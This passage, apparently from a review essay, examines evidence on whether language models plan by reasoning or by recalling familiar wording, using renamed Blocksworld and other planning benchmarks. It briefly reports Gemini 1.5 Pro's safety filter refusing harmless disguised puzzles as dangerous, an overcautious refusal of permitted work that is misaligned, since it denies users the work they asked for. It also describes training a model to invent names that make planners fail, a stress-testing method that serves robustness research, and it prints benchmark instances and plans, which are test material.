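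To test whether many of GPT-4's failed plans were nearly right, the researchers passed its one-shot plans to LPG, a planner that repairs a given plan. For ordinary Blocksworld, LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average when it started from GPT-4's plans, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random plan of the same length. With the misleading names, GPT-4's plans did not help LPG, which needed 16.1 steps on average from them and 15.8 from an empty plan.

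Feedback did not help much with the disguised version either. The researchers took 50 failed instances from each version, sent VAL's error messages back to GPT-4, and let it try again up to 15 times. It eventually solved 41 of the ordinary instances but only 5 of those with misleading words. In both cases, the messages identified which action had failed and which precondition was missing. If anything, the selection should have favoured the disguised version, because GPT-4 had failed the ordinary instances despite their helpful names, whereas it had failed nearly every disguised instance, including the easy ones.

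### Should reasoning survive a change of names?

Valmeekam and colleagues first asked whether GPT-4's performance rested only on the rules in the prompt, or also on the common-sense knowledge that words such as "block" and "on the table" bring to mind. GPT-4 could do very little without the familiar words, so its performance clearly depended on them. They then drew the stronger conclusion that the earlier successes were probably due to pattern matching "rather than reasoning (which should be robust to name change)". This conclusion follows only if a system that reasons can do without the familiar words.

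One objection is that meaningful names are a legitimate help to reasoning. Someone who reads "on the table" knows that a block cannot also be on top of another block. The Blocksworld rules imply this without stating it, because picking up a block from the table removes the fact that it is there, and stacking it doesn't restore that fact. A solver who sees only "planet" and "craves" has to work this out from the action descriptions or do without it. A person who solved a new problem using knowledge of how objects behave would be reasoning, not remembering a plan. On this view, the drop in GPT-4's score shows how much it relied on background knowledge of every kind, and memorised solutions may be only a part of that.

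Misleading words can also affect results for reasons unrelated to planning. When the group later tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on Mystery Blocksworld, the model returned no plans because its safety filter classed the problems as possibly dangerous.

The group's human study covered only ordinary Blocksworld, so it doesn't show how well people would do on the disguised versions. Fifty people each received one instance, with the same description as the models and a solved example, and 39 found a valid plan, a much better rate than GPT-4's. The Tower of Hanoi experiments by Kotovsky and Kushmerick suggest that people would find the disguised versions harder, but mainly before they had mastered the rules. GPT-4 had no comparable opportunity to practise, and in most conditions it wrote only the plan. When the example encouraged it to write out each state, its score with misleading words rose from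 26 to 54, which is still only 9 per cent.

The objection therefore weakens the inference, but the result is still informative. If good names only made reasoning easier, we would expect a reasoning system to lose some accuracy without them and recover part of it with feedback. GPT-4 lost nearly all of its accuracy and recovered little. This fits recall of wording better than reasoning helped by good names, but the experiments described so far cannot fully distinguish the two.

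### Giving the model the translation

In a later experiment, reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 the dictionary that translates Mystery Blocksworld back into Blocksworld. The dictionary restores the information that the new names had removed, so this experiment comes closest to answering the objection about meaningful names, although they did not present it as an answer.

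The prompt began with the same misleading description as before, followed by a suggestion to think of the objects as alphabet blocks that a single hand stacks in towers on a table. It then gave the meaning of every fact and of the four actions. For example, "province" meant that nothing was on top of a block, and "harmony" meant that the hand was empty. The answer still had to use the misleading words.

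GPT-4 reached only 10 per cent on the disguised version of Blocksworld, compared with about 35 per cent on the ordinary version. Language models are good at translating between equivalent descriptions, and the researchers had predicted that most of the gap would disappear if GPT-4 could combine this skill with its ability to solve ordinary Blocksworld problems. It could then translate the problem into familiar terms, solve it and translate the plan back.

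Translation mistakes could explain this result only if they were surprisingly common. If translating and solving are separate steps, GPT-4 would have to get the whole translation right only about 29 per cent of the time for its score to fall from 35 to 10 per cent. The instance described above has twelve items to translate, counting seven starting facts, one goal and the four actions in its shortest plan. A model that translated each item correctly 90 per cent of the time would get all twelve right 28 per cent of the time. An error rate of one in ten seems high for replacing words with the dictionary in view.

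It is more likely that GPT-4 often did not translate the problem at all. The prompt only said that it "may find it helpful" to do so. A stricter experiment would have required the model to write out the translated problem, solve it, and translate the plan back, and would have scored each step separately. That would show whether GPT-4 did not use the suggested method or could not carry it out.

Even so, the result rules out the simplest version of the objection. GPT-4 had all the information that the ordinary names convey but could make little use of it. Someone who solved ordinary Blocksworld by reasoning would probably have used the dictionary. GPT-4's success on ordinary Blocksworld therefore seems to have depended on the usual wording, as we would expect if it was recalling wording.

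### o1 and "approximate reasoning"

Newer models of the same general kind did better on ordinary Blocksworld but hardly improved on the disguised version. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first versions of its o1 series of reasoning models, and Valmeekam and colleagues tested them within a week. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, added further results in October. The table gives zero-shot scores out of 600, with a dash where the papers give no result:

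| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 | 21 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, solved slightly more ordinary instances than o1-mini, but o1-mini solved 23 times as many with misleading words. A model's score on ordinary Blocksworld is evidently a poor guide to its score without the familiar words. However, o1-mini's advantage was fragile, and it solved only 3.5 per cent of the instances with random strings.

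The researchers worried that the published disguise might have entered o1's training data, so they replaced its names with new random strings and also rewrote the prompt. This makes it hard to explain why o1-preview's valid plans dropped from 317 to 224. The older disguise may have been in its training data, random strings may be harder to handle than English words, or the new wording may have played a part. Testing the new strings in the old prompt would have helped to separate these explanations. Still, because the strings were new, the 224 valid plans cannot have come from remembering how those strings usually follow one another.

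Renaming also lowered accuracy in a second domain, Logistics, where o1-preview solved 94 per cent of 200 instances with ordinary names and 52 per cent with newly generated random ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues had argued that language models work by approximate retrieval. After these results, they still said this of models like GPT-4 and Llama, but wrote that o1 "seems to have been trained to be an approximate reasoner". This was partly a guess, since OpenAI had published few details about how o1 worked. They supposed that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, had taught o1 to produce useful chains of intermediate steps.

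The researchers kept the word "approximate" because o1-preview was unreliable even with ordinary names. It solved only 24 per cent of 110 larger instances, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions. When given 100 problems made impossible by an added goal, it recognised 27 as impossible and produced a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 instances in every version, in about a quarter of a second each.

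The new description is hard to reconcile with the original inference. If reasoning should be robust to a change of names, then o1-preview fails the test, because its accuracy fell by 45 percentage points when the names were misleading. The researchers nevertheless credited it with a form of reasoning, and they were probably right. But if a system can reason and still lose nearly half its successes when the names change, a drop in accuracy cannot by itself show that a system is not reasoning. The score on the renamed version is better evidence than the size of the drop. GPT-4's score was close to zero, and o1-preview's was far too high to come from guessing.

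The drop may also exaggerate how much o1-preview depended on familiar names. The model took an average of 40 seconds on ordinary Blocksworld, 83 seconds with misleading words and 111 seconds with random strings. The researchers noticed that its use of reasoning tokens levelled off on harder problems, and suspected a limit that might be lowering its accuracy. If unfamiliar names make each step take longer, such a limit will cause more failures in the disguised versions, even when the model uses the same method in every version. The model also sometimes gave up too soon, wrongly declaring 11.5 per cent of the solvable instances impossible in a one-shot test with random strings. It never did this with ordinary names.

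These results don't rule out recall of strategy, because a model that works out that `kip9uw781pv62umn` means putting something down can then apply the usual Blocksworld strategy. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so outsiders could not check whether the model recognised Blocksworld beneath the strings. Kharlapenko and colleagues were later able to check this with QwQ-32B. The results do count against the idea that o1-preview could produce plans only by continuing familiar text.

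### A public disguise

Language models could now have memorised Mystery Blocksworld, which was designed to prevent this. Valmeekam and colleagues released the disguised instances in a public repository as part of a collection of about 26,250 prompts. Papers about the test also print the misleading names, complete prompts and correct plans.

One published o1-preview answer solves the instance with misleading words that the September 2024 paper prints, in which object *b* craves object *c* and the goal is for *c* to crave *b*. The model gave the correct plan of feast, succumb, attack and overcome, and listed the preconditions and effects of each action without mentioning blocks. The PlanBench paper had used the same instance, with the same objects and plan, as the solved example in its prompts more than a year earlier. The model may well have reasoned from the rules, but nobody can tell from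 the answer alone whether it derived this plan or had seen it.

New names are easy to generate with code in the repository. They prevent a model from relying on old strings it has learned, but every new disguise still uses the same 600 instances and the same underlying plans. The strings made for o1 have also been published, so a good score on either published disguise is weaker evidence of reasoning for models trained since then than it was for GPT-4. Models that fail on these disguises do so despite any help from their training data.

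## Renamed competition domains and the models of 2025 and 2026

Mystery Blocksworld covered only one domain, and its substitute names soon became public. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a much larger renaming experiment with new instances of eight domains. The revised version, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, adds Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many instances with random names as with ordinary ones.

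### Eight domains under random names

The domains come from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. They include Blocksworld, Miconic (moving passengers by lift) and Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts). In Childsnack, a kitchen makes sandwiches and serves them to children, some of whom have allergies. In Floortile, robots paint a pattern on a floor, and in Rovers, planetary vehicles collect samples and send back data. In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto goal squares but cannot pull them. In Transport, vehicles deliver packages across a road network.

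The 45 new instances of each domain, 360 in all, followed the competition's range of sizes. The largest had 470 lift passengers or 78 Sokoban boxes, and the reference planner's longest plan had 1,438 actions. Corrêa and colleagues then copied every instance, replacing the names of all actions, predicates and objects with random strings. Both versions were in PDDL, so they avoided the differences in style that complicated the plain-language prompts of Mystery Blocksworld.

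Each prompt also contained a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples, one from Logistics and one from Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms. Because these domains differed from the one being tested, a model could not succeed by copying the example plans with different objects. In the original version of the study, running all 720 prompts cost about $100 with GPT-5 and $9 with DeepSeek R1.

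| Model | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) | Second score as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The best classical planner solved 234 instances with ordinary names and the same number with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat that score with ordinary names and came within three instances of it with random strings. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that does not write out long reasoning before it answers, solved none with random strings. The other four language models are reasoning models. The difference between GPT-4.1 and these models resembles the earlier one between GPT-4 and o1-preview on Mystery Blocksworld, but the problems here are far larger and more varied.

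Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 231 valid plans written in new random strings, which it could not have done by recalling wording. It must have either recalled strategies for domains it recognised or derived its plans from the rules.

The share in the last column is a poor measure of ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model in the study, also kept 94 per cent of its score, going from 155 instances to 146, although it solved far fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its small overall loss also conceals large changes within domains:

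| Domain (45 instances each) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary → random | GPT-5, ordinary → random | DeepSeek R1, ordinary → random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 21 → 28 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 |
| Childsnack | 38 → 25 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 |
| Floortile | 6 → 5 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 |
| Miconic | 23 → 9 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers | 6 → 8 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 |
| Sokoban | 9 → 5 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 |
| Spanner | 30 → 39 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 |
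| Transport | 22 → 27 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 |

GPT-5 solved between four and nine fewer instances in every domain. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14 fewer in Miconic and 13 fewer in Childsnack, but nine more in Spanner and seven more in Blocksworld. Random strings contain less information than ordinary names, so something else must explain the gains. Chance probably accounts for part of them, since the model attempted each instance only once. Unfamiliar names may also have led the model to reason for longer and check more of its steps. Because gains in some domains can offset losses in others, a nearly unchanged total does not show that the names made no difference.

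### Which domains Gemini recognised

Renaming a domain tests for recall of strategy only if the model doesn't recognise the domain. Corrêa and colleagues therefore read the reasoning that Gemini 3.1 Pro returned with its answers to the renamed instances. The model recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the random strings, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

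Replacing ordinary names with random strings reduced the number of instances Gemini 3.1 Pro solved by seven both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it apparently did not (from 141 to 134). If the model had depended on recognising a domain, it should have done much worse in the second group, but it still solved 74 per cent of the renamed instances there. This is the best evidence in the study that the model can work out plans from the rules alone.

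It is not decisive, because nobody assigned recognition at random. The domains that the model recognised may differ from the others in ways that also affect how much renaming hurts. The results for the other models suggest that they do:

| Model | Recognised by Gemini 3.1 Pro (180 instances), ordinary → random | Not recognised by it (180 instances), ordinary → random |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
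| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 → 65 | 97 → 81 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

After renaming, GPT-5 lost 41 per cent of its successes in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but only 17 per cent in the other four domains. R1 lost 76 and 24 per cent respectively. If renaming makes the first four domains especially difficult, Gemini 3.1 Pro should have lost more there too. Recognising the domains may have prevented this, in which case its equal losses across the two groups would hide a real benefit from recognition. Gemini 2.5 Pro complicates this argument, since it did better in the first four domains with random strings than with ordinary names. To take the comparison further, we would need to know which domains each model recognised.

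The domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not recognise also tend to have simpler strategies. In Spanner, the worker can pick up every spanner on the way to the gate, and in Miconic, the lift can fetch passengers one at a time. Someone new to either domain could work out these strategies from the rules. In Sokoban, by contrast, a box pushed into a corner can never come out, and no simple strategy solves every instance. The 134 successes are therefore good evidence that the model can derive simple strategies, but weaker evidence that it can derive difficult ones.

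Reasoning traces are also an incomplete record. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Google's public interface returns only a high-level summary of Gemini's reasoning, so the model might identify a domain in a passage that the summary omits. Even a full trace may leave out something that influenced the answer. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, warn that a written rationale "need not reflect the computation behind the answer", and base all their measurements on validated plans instead. A trace that names Sokoban is therefore good evidence that the model recognised the domain, but the lack of a name is weaker evidence that it did not.

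An experiment could randomise whether a model knows the domain by adding a sentence that identifies it to a random half of the renamed prompts. In Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner, the difference in success between the two halves would measure how much knowing the domain helps. The prompts would also need examples that don't hint at the domain. Every prompt includes a solved example from Logistics, which is similar to Transport and may have made Transport easier to recognise.

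### Blocksworld retold as a graph

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly. They noticed that Gemini's reasoning referred to stacks even though the prompt listed the facts about the blocks in scrambled order, and suspected that the model was using prior knowledge of the domain. They therefore rewrote the problem as rearranging a graph, a set of nodes connected by links. The table becomes a root node, each tower becomes a chain of nodes leading away from the root, and the arm becomes a "transfer node" that can hold one node at a time. A clear block becomes a leaf, a node with nothing attached beyond it. The four actions detach a leaf from the root or another node and attach it somewhere else.

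Every plan for the blocks corresponds to a plan for the graph, so the graph problem is a disguised version of Blocksworld. Besides changing the names, the graph prompt explains its rules in structured English, while the ordinary prompt uses PDDL.

Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well in both versions. The researchers used three sets of problems, which grew in different ways:

| What grows | Instances | Solved as blocks | Solved as a graph |
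|---|---|---|---|
| Towers, their height and the number of target blocks | 33 | 16 | 14 |
| Number of towers, with one target block in each | 43 | 14 | 13 |
| Height of the towers | 48 | 13 | 14 |

The totals are again similar, but many individual results differ between the two versions. In the set where everything grows, the model solved 16 of 33 instances as blocks and 14 as a graph. It solved eight in both versions, eight only as blocks and six only as a graph, so 14 results changed. It failed on the smallest graph problem, which needs 22 actions, but solved one that needs 1,284.

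Such changes also weaken the comparison between recognised and unrecognised domains. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro's net loss of seven instances in each group came from losing 14 and gaining seven others. The standard error would be about √21, or 4.6 instances, for each net loss and about √42, or 6.5, for the difference between them. Although the observed losses are identical, the true losses could then plausibly differ by a dozen instances in either direction.

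Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the graph version rules out reliance on knowledge about physical blocks and memorised stacking methods. The results show that Gemini 3 Pro can plan without the usual words. They are weaker evidence against memorised methods, because the method for blocks applies directly to the graph. To free a node, the model must first detach everything beyond it, just as it must remove the blocks on top of a target block. It could derive this requirement from the rules, or match the chains to towers and reuse a method learned from blocks.

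The main problem sets also suit a simple method. Each tower contains at most one target block, and the lowest block of the goal tower already stands where it should. The shortest plan moves every covering block to the table and then builds the goal tower. If *T* is the set of target blocks and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of *b*, its length is

2 Σ depth(*b*) + 2(|*T*| − 1)

where the sum runs over the blocks in *T*. In the smallest problem, seven blocks cover one target and three cover the other, so the plan needs 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions. A model that clears the targets and then stacks them will therefore produce a shortest plan without searching for one.

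When the researchers put two target blocks in each tower, moving a block straight to its goal position while clearing a tower could sometimes shorten the plan. Gemini 3 Pro still found valid plans for 18 of 50 ordinary Blocksworld instances, but only five of those plans were as short as possible. Most of the others were about 25 to 35 per cent too long, which the researchers attribute to a less efficient clearing method. The prompt required only a correct plan, so the extra steps were not mistakes, but they suggest that the model applied a familiar routine to each problem instead of working out the best approach.

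### The cost of unfamiliar names

Renamed instances took more reasoning even when the models solved them. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens with random strings than with ordinary names, and suggest that the extra reasoning makes up for the names' lost meaning. Some of the increase may come from the random strings being longer, since the model has to repeat them each time it mentions an action or object.

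In the revised study, reasoning ran up to the limit of 65,536 tokens. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, across all their problem sets. At that rate, 65,536 tokens would cover a plan of about 1,400 steps. If unfamiliar names raised the rate to 85 tokens per step, the limit would allow only about 770 steps. The reference planner's longest plans for Blocksworld and Rovers had 1,194 actions, so a model could run out of tokens on the largest renamed instances even if it could otherwise solve them.

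Evidence from smaller models supports this possibility. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a language model proposes and repairs plans while VAL and a classical planner check them. With gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the system solved every Blocksworld instance that used ordinary names or random strings, but only 76.7 per cent of those that used the misleading words of Mystery Blocksworld. With Qwen3-32B, the misleading words made the reasoning so long that each call needed a larger token budget. The paper concludes that the obstacle was the depth of reasoning in each call, and that more rounds of repair would not remove it.

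Token counts could also help detect recognition. QwQ-32B used about a tenth as many tokens when it identified a disguised Blocksworld as when it did not. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning grew much less in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport than in the other four domains, that would support the evidence about recognition from the traces, without depending on whether recognition appears in the summaries.

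### Renaming a domain in steps

The October 2026 experiment in which Debnath and colleagues renamed Blocksworld in steps gives a bleaker picture. The full results for Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model that Alibaba released in 2024, show where the drop occurred:

| Names replaced | Valid plans (of 40) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 67.5% |
| A quarter | 25 | 62.5% |
| Half | 19 | 47.5% |
| Three quarters | 15 | 37.5% |
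| All | 16 | 40.0% |

The model never refused to answer. Its additional failures came from malformed actions and actions whose preconditions did not hold. The instances were small and came from a pool in which the median shortest plan had four actions and the longest had ten. A drop to 40 per cent on such problems looks much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 out of 245 on problems that can need hundreds of steps.

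The choice of model explains much of the contrast. Qwen 2.5-72B is not a reasoning model, and GPT-4.1, a comparable model, lost all its successes in the experiment by Corrêa and colleagues. Qwen also had little room to reason. Debnath and colleagues instructed it to work through the changes of state but return only the final sequence of actions, and they capped its output at 2,048 tokens. In a more recent study, DeepSeek R1 needed about 14,000 tokens on average for ordinary Blocksworld problems, and nearly twice as many when the names were random words. The Qwen result is therefore evidence about a model that must answer almost immediately. Debnath and colleagues make no claim about frontier models.

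Their other results show how uncertain the effect is even for Qwen. The same model solved 12 of 40 instances with ordinary names and 14 of 40 in a separately generated, fully disguised set, and the researchers have no explanation for this. A smaller model in the same family, Qwen 2.5-14B, solved 16 with ordinary names and none in disguise. The stepwise experiment is the better test because it uses the same instances throughout, but it still doesn't give a precise estimate of the effect.

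Partial renaming can help separate recall of wording from recall of strategy. A model that needs only to recognise the domain should keep succeeding while enough familiar names remain and then decline sharply, whereas one that relies on familiar words at each step should decline more steadily. Qwen's scores fell mostly between a quarter and three quarters of names changed, which fits either account when there are only 40 instances. In *EvoPlan*, GPT-4o, a model without long written reasoning, solved 34 per cent of ordinary Blocksworld instances and none with either set of new names. It solved 27 per cent when the actions had new names but the goal remained in ordinary words, so a few familiar words may have been enough to reveal the domain.

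Counting how many of the failed plans used the original action names would also help, because that error is a telltale sign that a model is recalling wording. Debnath and colleagues counted such plans only as failures.

### Names chosen to make models fail

Random names are not necessarily the hardest for a model to plan with. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. The small model proposed a complete set of new names for a domain, and a DeepSeek reasoning model then tried to solve an instance that used them. The small model was rewarded when the plan failed, and rewarded further for choosing words far in meaning from the originals. A symbolic solver confirmed that the renamed instances could still be solved.

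They tested the names on DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both in versions from the first half of 2025. Besides Blocksworld, they used two simple grid tasks. In one, an agent goes to a given object, and in the other, it fetches a key and unlocks a door. The prompts described the tasks in plain language. Each figure below is based on 250 instances, each attempted once.

| Task and model | Ordinary names | Random English words | Names from the trained model |
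|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| Unlock a door, R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock a door, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go to an object, R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Go to an object, o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |

The two kinds of new name help to separate lost recall from interference. Random words remove the familiar wording, so a model that depended on it should fail with them, but R1 still unlocked the door in 73 per cent of cases. When the names came from the trained model, its success fell to 14 per cent, although the task and its rules were the same. Losing access to a memorised plan cannot explain this further drop, so the names themselves must have disrupted the model's reasoning. A model can therefore fail on a renamed domain even when it can solve the task without the original names.

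Obadinma and Zhu then asked R1 to work out an ordinary meaning for each invented name, and rewrote the task with R1's translations. This is close to the stricter experiment that would have clarified why GPT-4 failed to use a dictionary for Mystery Blocksworld. In the task of going to an object, R1 recovered most of the meanings, including those in sets of names it had previously failed with, and then planned well with the translated version. It had somewhat more trouble in Blocksworld but still recovered most of them.

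R1 could therefore do both parts separately, but often failed when it had to do them together. Obadinma and Zhu call this a gap between understanding a domain and planning in it. The results fit that description, but the translated task is familiar again, so recall may have helped R1 solve it. The experiment shows that R1 could identify what the names meant, but it cannot show how R1 then found its plans.

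In Blocksworld, R1 also corrected itself less often with sets of names that caused most plans to fail. It used expressions such as "wait" about 43 times per answer with those sets, compared with 68 times with sets that caused few failures, so it seems to have noticed fewer of its own mistakes. With up to three rounds in which a verifier reported what had gone wrong, R1's success on Blocksworld under the trained model's names rose from 33 to 76 per cent, while o4-mini's rose only from 40 to 44 per cent. GPT-4 had gained little from many more rounds of feedback on Mystery Blocksworld, so R1 was clearly better than GPT-4 at using the rules once it knew where it had broken them.

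These names were chosen by searching for failures, so the scores are close to a worst case. They do not measure how well models handle the unfamiliar names they would normally encounter, and they are a poor basis for estimating how much of a model's ordinary success comes from memory. They are more useful as a warning about robustness, because a planning system may produce bad plans for a problem it can solve if the user gives the actions odd names.

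For a related reason, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues randomise the names of objects but not those of actions in their tests of language-model agents, because they argue that disguising actions tests symbol manipulation. This suits measuring how well an agent would perform in practice, where action names normally mean something. It is less suitable for detecting recall, because the model may recognise the domain from the action names.

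Gemini 3.1 Pro appears to be the newest model with published results on renamed competition domains. Pereira and colleagues tested the later GPT-5.6 Sol on newly invented domains instead. Repeating the experiment with random strings on the latest models would show whether the remaining gap of 14 instances has closed, but the gap is already so small that the result would add little. The experiment also would not show whether the models had recognised the domains, since they may have read about all eight.

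## Programs for familiar problems retold as new stories

When a model writes each plan itself, unfamiliar names make every step harder, so a long plan can fail even if the model has understood the problem. If the model instead writes a generalized plan as a program, the names matter only while it is finding a strategy and turning it into code. Renaming experiments with such programs therefore test more directly whether the model can find a strategy.

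### GPT-4 without the names

When one of GPT-4's programs failed on a training instance, Silver and colleagues sent the model the Python error, a warning about a possible infinite loop, a note that the plan was malformed, or VAL's explanation of what was wrong with the plan. They held ten separate conversations for each of seven domains and tested each final program on 30 instances, most of them much larger than the training instances.

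Four of the seven domains, Gripper, Miconic, Spanner and Ferry, were standard. In Ferry, a ferry moves cars one at a time. The researchers' version of Miconic has several buildings, each with its own lift. Two other domains came from a 2022 paper on generalized planning. In Delivery, newspapers go from a home base to the places that need them, and in Forest, a hiker crosses a grid with hills, water and a marked trail. The researchers invented the seventh, Heavy, in which items must be stacked in a box with heavier ones below lighter ones.

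They then repeated the experiment with every name replaced by a label such as `predicate1` or `operator1`:

| Domain | Solved with ordinary names | Solved without names |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 90% | 10% |
| Ferry | 80% | 0% |
| Forest | 100% | 11% |
| Gripper | 90% | 10% |
| Heavy | 60% | 0% |
| Miconic | 1% | 0% |
| Spanner | 10% | 0% |
| Average | 62% | 4% |

A program usually solved either all its test instances or none, so 10 per cent means roughly one successful conversation in ten.

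The drop resembles GPT-4's collapse on Mystery Blocksworld, but the results on Heavy show that lost recall of the domain cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4 had never encountered Heavy, yet it often solved the domain with ordinary names and never without them. Solving Heavy requires sorting the items by weight and starting with the heaviest. The predicate `heavier` suggests sorting, whereas a model that sees only a numbered label has to infer from the facts that the relation orders the items.

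In the Spanner domain, by contrast, GPT-4's programs nearly always failed even with ordinary names, although its training data probably included the domain's definition. It typically proposed collecting all the spanners and then tightening all the nuts, without accounting for the rule that the worker can only walk one way. A model may therefore have seen a domain in training and still be unable to recall a working strategy for it.

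The researchers found one likely case of recall. GPT-4 correctly stated that no simple program solves Sokoban, but they suspect it was repeating this from its training data. It failed to recognise that the same is true of Slitherlink, a loop-drawing puzzle that appeared in the 2023 planning competition.

### Checking the strategy before writing the code

In Silver and colleagues' method, GPT-4 turns its first strategy directly into code, and a program that faithfully implements a wrong strategy is hard to repair. Stein and colleagues therefore have the model first write the strategy as pseudocode, a structured outline close to a program, and test it. The model follows the pseudocode itself to produce plans for six small instances, and VAL checks them. If a plan fails, the model must identify which part of the pseudocode caused the error, and why, before revising it. In one Logistics example,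 the first version loaded a package onto an aeroplane while the package was still inside a truck. The model traced the failure to a missing unloading step and added it.

The model can revise the pseudocode up to five times. It then writes up to five initial programs, with up to three revisions of each, and the system keeps the program that solves the most of the six small instances. Over 17 domains, GPT-4o's average coverage was 58 per cent with this method, up from 37 per cent with the older one. The reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best average, 82 per cent, using slightly different numbers of new programs and revisions.

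### The costumed domains

Stein and colleagues also wrote costumed and anonymised versions of the seven domains that Silver and colleagues had used. They chose the new names in the costumed versions by hand. In costumed Ferry, for example, a squirrel carries nuts between trees, one at a time. The table gives GPT-4o's average coverage over three runs for each version. Hiking is Stein and colleagues' name for Forest.

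| Domain | New story | Original | Costumed | Anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Seedlings go from a nursery to future gardens | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ferry | A squirrel carries nuts between trees | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Gripper | A boat with space for two chests sails between hideouts | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Heavy | Tasks go into a schedule, easiest first | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hiking | A traveller crosses a grid on which red cells form a path | 33% | 100% | 67% |
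| Miconic | Machines switch modes to set up and submit processes | 68% | 67% | 33% |
| Spanner | A squirrel climbs a tree, collecting nuts to feed its babies | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Average | | 76% | 76% | 35% |

GPT-4o cannot have memorised the costumes, because the version used dates from August 2024, about a year before the paper appeared.

The equal averages for the original and retold versions are partly a coincidence. Hiking gained 67 points, which offset losses of 33 points in Gripper, 33 in Spanner and one in Miconic. With three runs per domain, a single program can account for a 33-point change. Stein and colleagues describe Spanner as the only domain that got worse, which is true of the best run in each domain but not of the averages. If we treat the seven domains as a sample, the 95 per cent interval for the average effect of retelling runs from a loss of about 31 points to a gain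 of about 31. The results show that GPT-4o could usually handle a new story, but they do not rule out that the new story lowered its scores.

The fall from 33 to 0 per cent on Spanner could easily be chance, because GPT-4o wrote one perfect program in three attempts for the original and none for the retold version. The new story may also have caused errors, since a real squirrel can climb down a tree but the one in the story can only go up. GPT-4 had already tended to make a similar mistake with the original, assuming that the worker could turn back.

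### Reasoning or a familiar strategy

Stein and colleagues conclude that language models are "capable of actual reasoning over potential strategies for a domain" and do not only replicate solutions from their training data. They limit this conclusion to domains with some connection to the real world.

The first part of the conclusion is well supported. A memorised plan for Ferry, or a memorised program that used Ferry's action names, would not work in the version about squirrels and nuts unless the model translated it. GPT-4o succeeded in most of the retold domains, so recall of wording cannot explain its results.

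The claim about reasoning is harder to assess, because retelling a problem changes its text but not the strategy that solves it. One of GPT-4o's successful programs for the original Ferry goes through the cars one by one. If a car is not yet at its destination, the ferry sails to it, loads it, sails to the destination and unloads it. The same program solves the retold version once cars are replaced with nuts and sailing with jumping. The model could have recognised a fetch-and-carry problem and reused a method from Ferry, Logistics or one of the many ordinary programs for deliveries.

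Some of the new stories are easy to match to the originals. Delivery is still about delivering things, and Gripper still involves a carrier with two places. Miconic is a better test because its new story is further from the old one. It replaces lift travel with a process that needs one machine mode for its setup and another for its submission. GPT-4o did about as well with this version as with the original. This is the best evidence in the experiment for Stein and colleagues' conclusion, but it comes from three runs in one domain.

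A model that recalls a solution by analogy still has to match each new action to its counterpart in the familiar problem, account for the limit of one nut, and write code that handles every case. Many people would call that reasoning, but Kambhampati also requires the solver to be able to establish that the method works.

The simplicity of the strategies makes the question harder to settle. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a person could easily write generalized plans for all seven domains by hand. A capable model could plausibly derive these strategies or recall them, so its success would not show which it had done. A more revealing test would retell a problem as a story that resembles a different known problem. If the names made a transport problem sound like a sorting problem, a model that relied on analogy would tend to choose the wrong strategy, while one that worked from the rules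 could still find the right one.

### What meaningful names contribute

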